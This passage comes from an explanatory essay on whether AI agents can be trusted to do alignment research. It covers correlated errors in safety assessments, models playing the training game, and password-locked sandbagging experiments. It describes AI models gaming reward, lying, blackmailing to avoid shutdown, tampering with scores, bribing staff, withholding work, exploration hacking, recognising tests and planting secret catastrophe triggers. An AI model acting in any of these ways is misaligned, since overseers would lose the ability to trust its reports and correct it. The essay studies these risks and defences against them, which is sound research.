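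Clymer proposes a similar check on a larger scale. He would withhold everything published after 2020 from the agents and see how much of the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 they could rediscover. If they did very well, he would stop worrying about sloppy research and worry instead about whether he could trust agents more qualified for his job than he was.

Developers can also create the errors themselves. In a test that Bowkis and colleagues describe, one team has an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. For conceptual work, Carlsmith suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments, finding people who miss the flaw, and measuring whether AI assistance helps them see it. He also suggests testing a model's forecasts of events that happened after its training, or of what will happen in a simulated society that researchers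 can run forward.

These are the most useful prospective experiments for premise 2, because they can measure how often assisted evaluators accept bad work. But questions with known answers are mostly ones that evidence could settle, and a method that works on them may fail on questions that people can only argue about. A model may also recognise which questions people can already check. One of Clymer's critics thought that preventing this would require hiding so much knowledge from the model that it might no longer be useful for many kinds of research.

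### Could automated research improve its own evaluation?

Carlsmith accepts much of this uncertainty and proposes that developers first automate empirical alignment research, which people can judge fairly well. They can then use this automation to run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight and on how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Agents may propose methods that no person has thought of but that people can test. The improved methods would then help people judge conceptual research.

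Carlsmith also hopes for progress on judging the models that produce the work. Agents could test a model's behaviour in a vast range of situations and look for patterns that predict how it will behave elsewhere, or study its internal workings. If developers could tell what a model was trying to do, they would have some reason to trust its work even where they couldn't evaluate it. He accepts that the experiments might show that even the best oversight methods "don't go very far".

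The plan avoids circularity because its first step relies only on research people can already check. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study was an early attempt at that step, though people had to keep catching agents that gamed the score. Another of Carlsmith's readers asked why understanding better how models generalise would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution. It would help mainly by showing when to trust the model's opinion of the idea, so the final judgement would depend heavily on evidence about the model.

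Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025, but progress has been slow so far. He is not sure why. His best guess is that reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which his team has correct answers, so methods that work by improving the reasoning do not help either. If he is right, tests with known answers could mislead researchers, because a method could fail on those tasks and still work on the ones that matter.

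Leike thinks automated alignment research can succeed anyway. If models have poor taste in research, developers can have them replicate the most interesting results many times before relying on those results. He also says his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions that require taste, so automating the engineering would still speed the work up greatly. He seems right about speed, but a quick decision can still matter a great deal. For example, a team might choose its measure of honesty in an afternoon, and its agents might then spend months improving models by that measure.

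## Combining many results into one verdict on safety

If that measure of honesty is poor, every paper that relies on it may be wrong for the same reason, however carefully the agents worked. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system must weigh all the papers together. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability, given all the evidence, that the next system is not scheming. It may be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. It should be calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming do scheme.

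In this plan, each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next, so one mistake could let a scheming agent help assess its own successors. To use invented numbers, if each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 40%. Even evaluators who recognised every good paper could make this mistake, because they would also have to judge how far the papers depend on one another.

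### Ten passed tests

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent evidence will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, the risk of scheming is much higher than this person thinks. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

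Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and the system then passes ten tests for scheming. A safe system always passes. The tests all assume that the system cannot tell a test from real use, and the developer is 90% sure of this. If the assumption is true, a scheming system passes each test with probability 1/3, independently of the others. If the assumption is false, a scheming system recognises every test and passes them all.

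A scheming system therefore passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. A developer who treats the tests as independent would calculate that a scheming system passes all ten with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001. The developer would then put the chance that the system is scheming at 0.0001 / (1 + 0.0001), or about 0.01%.

But the tests are not independent, so a scheming system's chance of passing all ten is 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the assumption fails. The chance that the system is scheming is therefore 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%.

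| Tests passed | Chance of scheming, treating the tests as independent | Chance of scheming, allowing for the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

More tests of this kind will never bring the chance of scheming below 9%, because none of them can catch a scheming system that recognises them. If a scheming system had a 40% chance of passing a different kind of test, whether or not the assumption held, a pass would cut the chance of scheming from 9% to about 4%.

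The developer could also investigate the assumption, but would have to become about 99.99% sure of it to justify 0.01%. The perfect results should slightly lower its confidence in the assumption, from 90% to about 82%. Anthropic has studied an assumption of this sort. According to *Alignment is not solved*, its researchers looked inside their models to estimate how much the models' awareness of being tested affected the results. They removed a dataset that had caused much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, and the model ended up less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that such awareness explains only a small part of the recent improvement in test results.

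### Why results go wrong together

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may be copies of one model or have learned from the same data. If a developer trained them with the same reward model, they will also share its biases.

Using models from several companies provides less independence than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted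 wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI reviewer may miss another agent's mistakes for the same reason.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested how well models judge research. Even so, they are a good reason not to count agreement between three companies' models as three separate confirmations.

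Human reviewers also share biases, and agents may have learned some of them from human writing. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same subjects as the models do. The comparison covered only five subject areas, and the resemblance disappeared in a small set of later questions. If the resemblance is real, people would have trouble noticing some of the models' mistakes.

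When many projects use the same methods and concepts, their results are not independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether safety techniques also tend to fail together. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, that chance is 10%, and a single technique with a 1% chance of failing would be safer than all ten combined.

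Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. These three and debate also depend on work being substantially easier to judge than to produce, so a developer who combined them would have little protection if that were false. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

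Some dependencies between papers are hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even though a reviewer who compares them in pairs finds no connection. For example, suppose someone flips two coins and records how each one landed and whether they match. Knowing one of these three facts reveals nothing about either of the others, but knowing two of them settles the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training (gradient hacking), every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

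### Can the field learn from its mistakes?

Later work often exposes a field's mistakes, as it did with the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues claim that alignment lacks the safe feedback this requires. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, explains the difficulty as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but less informative.

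Developers who want an AI system to make money can move from safe feedback to direct feedback in steps. They can let it manage a pretend trading account, then a real one, then a whole company, and the losses along the way are mostly financial or legal. Griffin fears that alignment research has no such steps between a catastrophic direct test and safe substitutes, such as reviewers' approval, that may not reflect what matters.

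Recent experience counts against a strong version of this claim. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Developers noticed and measured these faults, then changed the training. Anthropic added training data to reduce behaviour such as blackmail, and Leike reported in January 2026 that its rate had been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

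Alignment researchers learn by trial and error, but only from failures they can see and that do limited harm. Leike says that his field is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thinks problems are particularly likely when systems become more powerful than people, partly because the systems then have many more ways to hide what they do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

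The usefulness of today's lessons depends partly on how gradually systems change. A commenter on Griffin's note was reassured that progress has been continuous and that the gaps between successive models have shrunk. Small steps should help with faults that first appear in a mild form. They may help less with scheming, because a system that learned to hide its aims would show fewer faults, and its developers might credit their training for the improvement.

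A commenter on Leike's post also argued that human science works partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field staffed by closely related models would lose much of this. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results during the transition and to prompt the models to avoid the errors they share. Such prompting should work for errors that somebody has already noticed.

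### Mapping, condensing and planting errors

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering. It is a diagram in which each claim is a point, with arrows leading to it from the claims that affect it. The analyst gives each claim a probability for every combination of the claims it depends on being true or false, and a computer calculates the remaining probabilities. For the ten tests, the diagram would have one point for scheming and one for the shared assumption, with arrows from both to every test, and would give the correct answer of 9%.

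If the analyst left out the assumption, the diagram would give 0.01%, so the tool depends on somebody having thought of the assumption. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no claims can also require 1,024 probabilities, and for a question like scheming most of them would be guesses. Even so, drawing the diagram would force reviewers to ask what assumptions each result depends on. Debate and similar methods don't yet combine results this way, because they mostly treat answers as steps in a logical argument, whereas here each answer is a probability that may depend on the others.

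One reader of the paper had built prototypes of a simpler tool that displayed each project's assumptions and data, so that a fault in one dataset would count against every project that used it. The reader had not yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

The task would also be easier with fewer results to combine. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but the developer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent periodically write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the developer would reward the first agent when the predictions were accurate. People could then check a handful of papers closely instead of skimming thousands.

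This measures how faithful the new papers are to the old ones, not whether either set is true. If all the old papers assume that a system cannot recognise a test, a summary based on that assumption will predict their conclusions very well. The summary might state the assumption where a reviewer would see it, but if both agents share the assumption, the summary could leave it out and the second agent would fill it in.

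Planted errors, which the previous section discussed for single papers and arguments, could also test how well reviewers combine evidence, by measuring how often they miss a false assumption that many papers share. The organisers could plant one such assumption in a set of otherwise sound papers and check whether the reviewers' final estimate allows for it. Reviewers who found every isolated mistake might still fail this test. However, the organisers can only plant assumptions they have thought of, so a good result would be weak evidence that reviewers can spot one that nobody has considered.

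Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can predict sets of related events. For example, an agent might estimate the chance that five banks all failed in a particular past year, without having seen data from that year. This would test the skill directly against known outcomes. However, banks have failed often enough for an agent to learn how their failures are related, and nobody has a comparable record of scheming systems. The paper presents all of these proposals as ideas for research and does not test any of them on real alignment assessments.

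### Objections to the argument

Some readers thought Bowkis and colleagues had misjudged the danger. One expected people to know that AI research contains slop, even if they could not tell where, and to give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, the main problem is lost productivity, and overconfidence is a smaller one.

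People will probably discount AI research, but discounting each paper separately does not correct for the assumptions the papers share. Suppose the developer in the earlier example distrusts the tests and assumes that a scheming system has an 80% chance of passing each one, instead of 40%. After ten passes, the developer will estimate the chance of scheming at about 10%, which is nearly right. After 100 passes, the estimate will be about 1 in 5 billion, although the true figure is still 9%. The discount would have to grow with the number of papers, and the developer would need to know how closely the papers depend on one another to work out how fast.

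An engineer who verifies physical AI systems thought the part people cannot supervise is smaller than the paper implies. In that field, engineers measure which relevant situations they have tested and keep looking for types of situation they have missed. Once they find a failure, they can turn it into an ordinary check. The engineer accepted that this would not solve the problem of correlated evidence, and expected the hardest cases to be those where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it. The ten-test example is one of these cases.

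Another reader had hoped that AI systems would build a theory of alignment from scratch, and thought the paper's criticisms applied only to a cruder plan of testing each new system. A good theory could replace many loosely related results. But people would still have to decide whether it described the system they were about to deploy, and every conclusion they drew from it would rest on the same assumptions.

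The commenter also complained that the paper neglects how problems are framed, and gave the example of the formula that financial analysts used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The analysts had estimated how closely the risks were related from a period when house prices only rose. Each model fitted that period, but the combined position was disastrously wrong once conditions changed. Similarly, in the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Researchers from outside the engineering teams had to introduce the idea that a crew might misunderstand what the automation was doing.

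Bowkis and colleagues name shared conceptual frameworks as a source of correlated error, and the loan example supports their warning. But their remedies mostly start from evidence researchers have already collected, and would not prompt anyone to ask whether the tests measure the right thing. Bringing in people from other fields might help, as it did in aviation. A developer would then have to judge whether a new framing was better than the old one, which is conceptual research, the kind people find hardest to check.

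## Why a model playing the training game might still do good work

Most of the problems so far have come from what evaluators miss, but Premise 4 is about the model. The premise is that training and selection elicit good research even from a model that cares only about its score, or wants a high score for some purpose of its own.

### What counts as playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult task. Alex's rewards come from human judgement and automatic measures, such as game scores. By the end of training, Alex plans well. It knows that it is in training, how people decide its rewards and what they tend to get wrong. Alex is playing the training game if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the researchers,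 and knowingly disregards their intentions whenever that earns more reward.

Playing the training game can earn more reward than plain honesty because evaluators make mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex, Cotra's hypothetical model, in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, Cotra expects that it would have received more reward for hiding or softening the discovery. Honesty can earn as much as the training game only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that dishonesty would earn more. Even then, the rewards would not favour honesty, because both strategies would earn the same.

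A model can play the training game without valuing reward for its own sake. *3 levels of threat obfuscation* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes three ways a model could hide its misalignment. In the simplest, the model wants a high score in the current episode (one complete attempt at a task) and behaves well because it expects to lose reward if people catch it misbehaving. In deceptive alignment, the model has some other aim and scores well for now as part of a longer plan. In gradient hacking, the model also protects that aim from training. For example, it might perform worse the further training moves it from the behaviour it prefers, to make that behaviour harder to train away.

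Karnofsky, who drew on a conversation with Christiano, considers the simple version very likely because ordinary training rewards it directly. Deceptive alignment requires more reasoning. A model rewarded for collecting cookies could just try to get cookies, but a deceptively aligned one has to reason each time that it wants something else, that people want it to get cookies, and that people are still in charge. This extra reasoning might be inefficient enough for training to remove it, though Karnofsky is not convinced. Christiano guessed, "without thinking carefully", that there was a 25% chance deceptive alignment would become a major challenge soon enough that the people then working on AI risk would have to deal with it. Karnofsky thinks gradient hacking is less likely still.

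"Scheming", in the broad sense used so far, could include a model that fools a grader to get a higher score. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for models that seek "problematic forms of power", which is closer to deceptive alignment. The difference matters for premise 4 because a model that seeks power might give up reward to sabotage research, while a model that seeks only a high score will not.

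A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms, whatever its goal. A power-seeking model might do this to hide an ability, and a reward-seeking model might do it if a poor result somehow earned more reward. Poor performance alone does not show that a model is sandbagging. *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the AI testing organisation METR, includes 32 cases in which models gave up on a task with ample resources left, and 103 in which they tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. A model that gives up may be holding back, or it may wrongly believe that it can do no more.

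### When good research is the best way to score

A model that pursues only reward is indifferent to whether its research is good or bad. If it can do sound work, and evaluators reliably reject everything else, sound work is its best way to earn reward. Similarly, a student who cares only about grades will still learn mathematics if there is no other way to pass the exam.

Suppose the model earns 1 point when evaluators accept its work and nothing when they reject it. They accept an honest attempt with probability s. They catch flawed work with probability d, so flawed work gets through with probability 1 − d. The model does better by being honest only if

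s > 1 − d.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns one point for each accepted submission and evaluators catch 50% of flawed work. Submitting flawed work then earns half a point on average. If evaluators would accept 70% of the model's honest attempts, honest attempts earn more. If the problem is harder and they would accept only 30%, flawed work earns more, so the model will submit that.

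| Chance that evaluators accept an honest attempt | Share of flawed work they must catch to make honesty pay |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10% |
| 70% | More than 30% |
| 30% | More than 70% |
| 5% | More than 95% |

Harder problems require better evaluators, but evaluators are likely to be at their worst on hard problems. They also have to catch the most convincing flawed work the model can produce. A reviewer might catch 95% of clumsy mistakes but only 20% of those a model has learned she overlooks, and the 20% is the rate that matters here. So premise 4 depends on premise 2, that evaluators can still judge work optimised to win their approval.

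A developer can make honest work more likely by changing the rewards. If evaluators deduct p points for flawed work that they catch, and nothing for an honest failure, flawed work earns (1 − d) − dp points on average. In the case where honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, any deduction above 0.4 points makes honesty the better choice. This works only if evaluators can tell a dishonest failure from an honest one. If they deduct p points from everything they reject, the deduction doesn't change which choice is better, and honesty is again better only when s > 1 − d.

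The condition also assumes that the model has to stick to one approach. With enough time, it could try honestly first and submit flawed work only when it fails. Suppose evaluators accept all good work and still catch half of the flawed work. If the model solves 70 problems out of 100 and submits flawed work on the other 30, evaluators will accept 85 answers, of which 82% are good. If it solves only 30, they will accept 65, of which 46% are good. This is partly encouraging, because the model does real research wherever it can. But the developer gets no warning when it can't, much as when models cheated on impossible coding tasks.

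To get that warning, the developer could give partial credit for admitting failure. A model that has already failed will report it if doing so earns more than 1 − d points, which is half a point here. It would still have an incentive to try, since success earns a full point. However, a model trying to withhold its best work could hide this by reporting failure every time and collecting the partial credit.

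A model may also be able to score well without doing any research. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra suggests that Alex might edit the record of its actions before people review it, alter the software that stores the scores they give, or bribe an employee with career help. She is unsure how often a model would try this in the lab, partly because people would be alarmed if they noticed. The developer also has to make all these options less attractive than honest research.

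A simple reward-seeker would be fairly easy to expose. Karnofsky suggests putting a model in an environment that rewards misbehaviour, letting it keep the reward and not training the behaviour away. A model that cares only about its score has no reason to behave well there. On research tasks, a developer could leave a known gap in the grading and see whether the model exploits it. A model with a longer-term goal might recognise the test and choose not to exploit the gap.

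### What better evaluators can achieve

Cotra argues that obvious improvements to training would change the game Alex plays without ending it. For example, Alex might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on. Magma's researchers might hope this teaches Alex to always be honest, in case someone better informed is judging. Cotra replies that Alex would know the series has to stop somewhere, so it could act as if Magma's best evaluators were always watching and keep exploiting the mistakes that even they make.

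That is a good objection to the hope of making Alex honest, but it is weaker against premise 4, which only requires good research. If the best available evaluators can accurately judge a certain kind of research, a model that behaves as if they were always watching will do that research well. Cotra accepts something close to this. She thinks that requiring Alex to prove or demonstrate its claims would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are unusually easy to produce and unusually decisive. She is much less hopeful about policy or economics, where people can interpret the same evidence in many ways and may be wrong about which kinds of evidence to trust. Some alignment research resembles the first group of fields, and some resembles the second.

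Cotra mainly fears what could happen after training. She assumes that Magma keeps building more powerful models and takes only obvious precautions. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, Alex may be able to get more reward by taking control of the rewards. Good research in the lab would not be evidence against this, because the same motive could produce both the good research and the later takeover. Premise 4 therefore holds for a reward-seeker only while the developer can stop it from taking its reward by force.

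Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests using the desire for reward differently. It describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce risk, and calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation". It proposes satisfying that drive with few resources, as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously, so that the AI can concentrate on being useful where people cannot easily check its work. This gives up the incentive that premise 4 relies on. An AI that wanted only reward would then have no reason to do the research well, so the proposal needs a model with some wish to help.

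### Models with longer-term goals

The honesty condition assumes that the model is trying to earn points. A model with a longer-term goal might accept a lower score to hide what it can do or keep a useful idea from its developers. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could still get good work out of such a model.

His hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has, they can use existing training methods to get the model to do it. He limits this to models that are not "wildly superhuman". People don't have to be able to do the task themselves, and they may spend a lot of time and use other AI systems to check the model's work.

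He borrows an example from Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. Suppose nobody on a team knows how to hack a certain computer, and a blue banana can be made to appear on its screen only by hacking it. A model could hack it but would hate to. If the hypothesis is right, the team can probably train the model to produce the banana, and everyone can see when it has succeeded.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the ability, and training can strengthen whatever leads the model to use it. Shulman contrasts this with a communist spy on the Manhattan Project. The spy had to produce results to keep his job, but his supervisors could not adjust his brain a little each time he happened to be more helpful. Training does something like that to a model, and this may be hard for the model to resist.

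However, training can only reward success that the model shows. If the model keeps failing to hack the computer, and nobody knows what a good attempt would look like, the team has nothing to reinforce. A model that deliberately avoids the successful behaviour in this way is exploration hacking.

Carlsmith's post *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* offers a possible reason for the model not to risk sandbagging. If the team can do the task, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, it can demonstrate the solution and train the model to copy it. That training might change the goals the model wanted to protect. So the model has to guess which tasks nobody else can do, without being able to coordinate reliably with the other systems. The post points out that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of training, would then be preventing the sandbagging. It also gives a weaker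 hypothesis, covering only tasks that people can already do and so can always demonstrate, though gradient hacking might make even that hypothesis false.

One commenter described a task on which the hypothesis would probably fail. Suppose a model has a secret phrase that will tell its copies when to start a catastrophe. Developers could check whether they had found the phrase, because a copy that saw it would behave terribly. But the model could make its chance of ever saying the phrase in training negligible. Good research ideas are usually less arbitrary than a secret phrase, so other people or models have a better chance of finding them independently. A model might still succeed in withholding an unusual idea.

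Another commenter complained that the hypothesis doesn't make clear what "capable" means. If it means that a small amount of training would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition. The hypothesis is informative only if there is some other evidence that the model has the ability. Experimenters can supply that evidence by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

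Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) expresses high uncertainty about how hard sandbagging is to prevent, and predicts that developers could easily train it away in some domains but would have little hope of doing so in others.

Even if Carlsmith's hypothesis is true, it helps with alignment research only where people can check the research. Where they can't, a model could withhold excellent ideas and still be rewarded in training for ideas that merely looked good.

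Checkable tasks could still be very useful. Developers could have the model find security flaws, report evidence of misalignment that people can confirm, or point out faults in how they oversee it. This help might let developers check more kinds of task and so get more help. But confirming the flaws a model reports does not show that it has reported every flaw it knows of, so the rare exceptions matter a great deal, particularly if nobody can identify them in advance.

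### A billion dollars and a reward button

A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 essay argued that people can get very valuable work from a reward-seeking AI without being good at evaluating that work. The commenter imagines an AI that cares only about getting its owner to press a reward button and cannot yet steal the button or brainwash her. She gives the AI $100,000 and asks it to make $1 billion. Once she has withdrawn the billion from the bank, she will wait a year before pressing the button and spend it looking for law-breaking or other "funny business". She needs only competent lawyers and accountants, because the police or a public outcry will probably expose much of what they miss.

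In the honesty condition, waiting a year raises d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner's accountants catch half of all frauds immediately and 80% of the rest come to light over the following year. Only 10% of frauds then escape detection, so the AI does better to earn the money honestly if its chance of succeeding that way is above 10%. The owner doesn't need to understand the AI's business strategy, because she can see the money in her account. If she misses a fraud, society will usually survive the mistake.

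Carlsmith's essay argued that distant results are hard to train on because they are few and slow to arrive. The commenter replied that people reached the Moon without first training on Moon landings. An AI that can make long-term plans could likewise work towards a distant reward without having practised on many projects that long. This seems right if the AI already has that ability and cares about the button, but a developer would have to find a way to produce such an AI.

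Another participant thought that if a highly capable AI could have seized the button during the year and didn't, that would be a strong reason for optimism about alignment. The first commenter agreed, but had meant an AI that couldn't seize the button, and the arrangement depends on this. *Reward button alignment*, a post on the same idea, compares the button to an addictive drug and calls the plan "terrible", because a powerful enough AI would want to take the button and wipe out anyone who might switch it off. A commenter on that post was more positive about using reward-seeking AIs for an intermediate period, since they might be less likely to scheme for long-term objectives.

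The commenter who proposed the billion-dollar example expects the method to fail if the owner asks the same AI for an argument that a planned superintelligence will be safe. The commenter thinks the AI would try to convince the owner rather than solve the problem.

Waiting a year would not help much. If nobody builds the superintelligence, reviewers have nothing like the bank account to check. If somebody builds it and the argument was wrong, the first clear evidence may be a takeover, after which nobody can withhold the reward. Reviewers' chance of catching a flaw therefore stays close to what they can achieve by reading the argument and running safe experiments. If that chance is 50%, the AI will do honest work only if it has a better than even chance of producing an honest argument that they accept.

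For some alignment research, it would be worthwhile to delay the reward. If an AI proposes a defence against jailbreaks, the developer could hold back most of the reward for a year while attackers try to break the defence. It could do the same with an experimental result while other teams try to reproduce it. Waiting takes time, which a developer racing to keep safety research ahead of more capable systems may not have.

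A delayed check also deters only a model that cares about what happens later. Cotra's appendices argue that a model that cares about immediate reward may tamper with its rewards even if people will probably discover it afterwards, while one that cares about something longer-term may hold back. Karnofsky warns that penalties long after the event could teach models to care about the longer term. If developers keep finding misbehaviour in audits or news reports and training against it, models may learn to predict future audits and look for ways to avoid or manipulate them, which could look a lot like deceptive alignment.

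A developer who delays rewards so that cheating isn't rewarded may be teaching the model to deceive people for longer. For this reason, *3 levels of threat obfuscation* suggests that developers may sometimes need to start over with a more principled way of preventing malicious behaviour instead of training against each incident. It acknowledges that they may not find a competitive one, and that the line between principled and unprincipled fixes is unclear.

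### Using a scheming model for a while

Carlsmith writes in his 2025 essay that trying to get safe alignment research from actively scheming models "should scare us". A developer that seems to be heading towards this situation should first look for another plan, such as holding back the development of more capable systems. It might also be able to use models that do not pursue long-term goals, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming.

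If the developer goes ahead anyway, Carlsmith sets three requirements. Evaluators must be able to establish that the research is as good as a top expert's and that the model has not sabotaged it. The developer must be able to overcome sandbagging, and it must block the model's other dangerous options, such as escaping from the company's computers or manipulating its staff.

Researchers have to rely mostly on output-focused evaluation with a scheming model, because the model might behave well in tests and, if it could manipulate its internal states, might also mislead anyone who tried to read them. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about getting empirical research from such a model than conceptual research.

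A scheming model's undetected flaws would also be more dangerous than a reward-seeker's. A reward-seeker submits whatever flawed work reviewers are likely to accept, regardless of what the flaw does afterwards, while a scheming model can choose, from the flaws reviewers would miss, the one that helps it most. Reviewers who caught the same share of flaws in both cases would therefore be much less safe with the scheming model.

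Carlsmith would therefore rely on a scheming model only temporarily, if at all, to get enough research from it to rule out scheming in the models the developer uses next. But ruling out scheming requires an overall safety assessment, which is partly conceptual. The developer would have to make that assessment while relying on work from a model it cannot trust, and the model's help would be hardest to check on conceptual questions.

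## Can training recover work that a model holds back?

Carlsmith hypothesised that if a model can do a task and people can check the result, training will nearly always get the model to do it. Several teams have tested versions of this by building models that sandbag, then trying to restore their performance. The researchers already know how well these models can do, so they can measure how much of that performance they recover.

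### Why training should work

In *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, a talk on these experiments, Fabien Roger explains why he expects training to work. A language model has a lot of control over what it writes, and can lie or write only in lower case if asked, but it has much less control over how training changes it. Training calculates which changes to the model's internal numbers would make a chosen answer more likely, then makes those changes regardless of the model's goals. Roger recalls that people used to tell GPT-3 it was an expert to get better answers, which had mixed results, and that training it to follow instructions worked much better.

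Training on a judgement works only if the judgement ranks better work above worse work and the model produces some better work for the training to reinforce.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a model could always write good papers but does so in only 1% of its attempts. An evaluator accepts 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones. In each round, the developer trains the model until its papers contain the same share of good ones as the accepted papers did. Each round multiplies the odds of a good paper by 80/20, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the share of good papers rises from 1% to 4%, 14%, 39%, 72% and, after five rounds, 91%.

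Although this evaluator is not very accurate, training on her judgements recovers most of what the model was holding back. The share of good papers would not change if she accepted good and bad papers equally often. If the model never wrote a good paper, the share would stay at zero even with a perfect evaluator.

Now suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 is bad in a way that this evaluator always accepts. Good papers still reach about 71% of the total after five rounds, but each round favours the convincing bad papers slightly more than the good ones. After 20 rounds, only about 10% are good. So the evaluator has to prefer good work to the most convincing bad work the model produces, not just to its usual bad work.

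A developer can also train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. This helps when the model rarely succeeds by itself, but it requires someone who can do the task.

### Models that needed a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password. A model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover. The main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with code and answering multiple-choice questions.

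On the tasks that required long answers, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because one chosen option contains much less information to learn from than a whole program does. On the code explanations, training on demonstrations improved the model quickly but never raised its score to the level it reached with the password.

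The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on answers from a weaker one, it did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its full ability. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have underestimated what Claude 3 could do.

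Training a model on one subject usually recovered performance in others too. Roger reports that training on mathematics brought one model's mathematics score to about 30%, and training only on programming brought it to about 28%. He warns that this carry-over depends on the model being unable to guess which subjects developers will train on.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, where the only feedback was whether each answer was right. In one version, they trained the model on the best 64 of the 640 answers it wrote each round, for 50 rounds. They recovered most of the performance on programming and code explanations, but did much worse on mathematics, where the model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reinforce. They recovered nothing when they started from a model that produced random text.

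These results support both halves of the argument. Training with a reliable judgement recovered hidden work when the model produced some of it by itself, and training on good demonstrations often recovered it too. For alignment research, good papers by human experts could serve as demonstrations. But if a model can do better research than any person, its developers may have no demonstrations as good as its best work.

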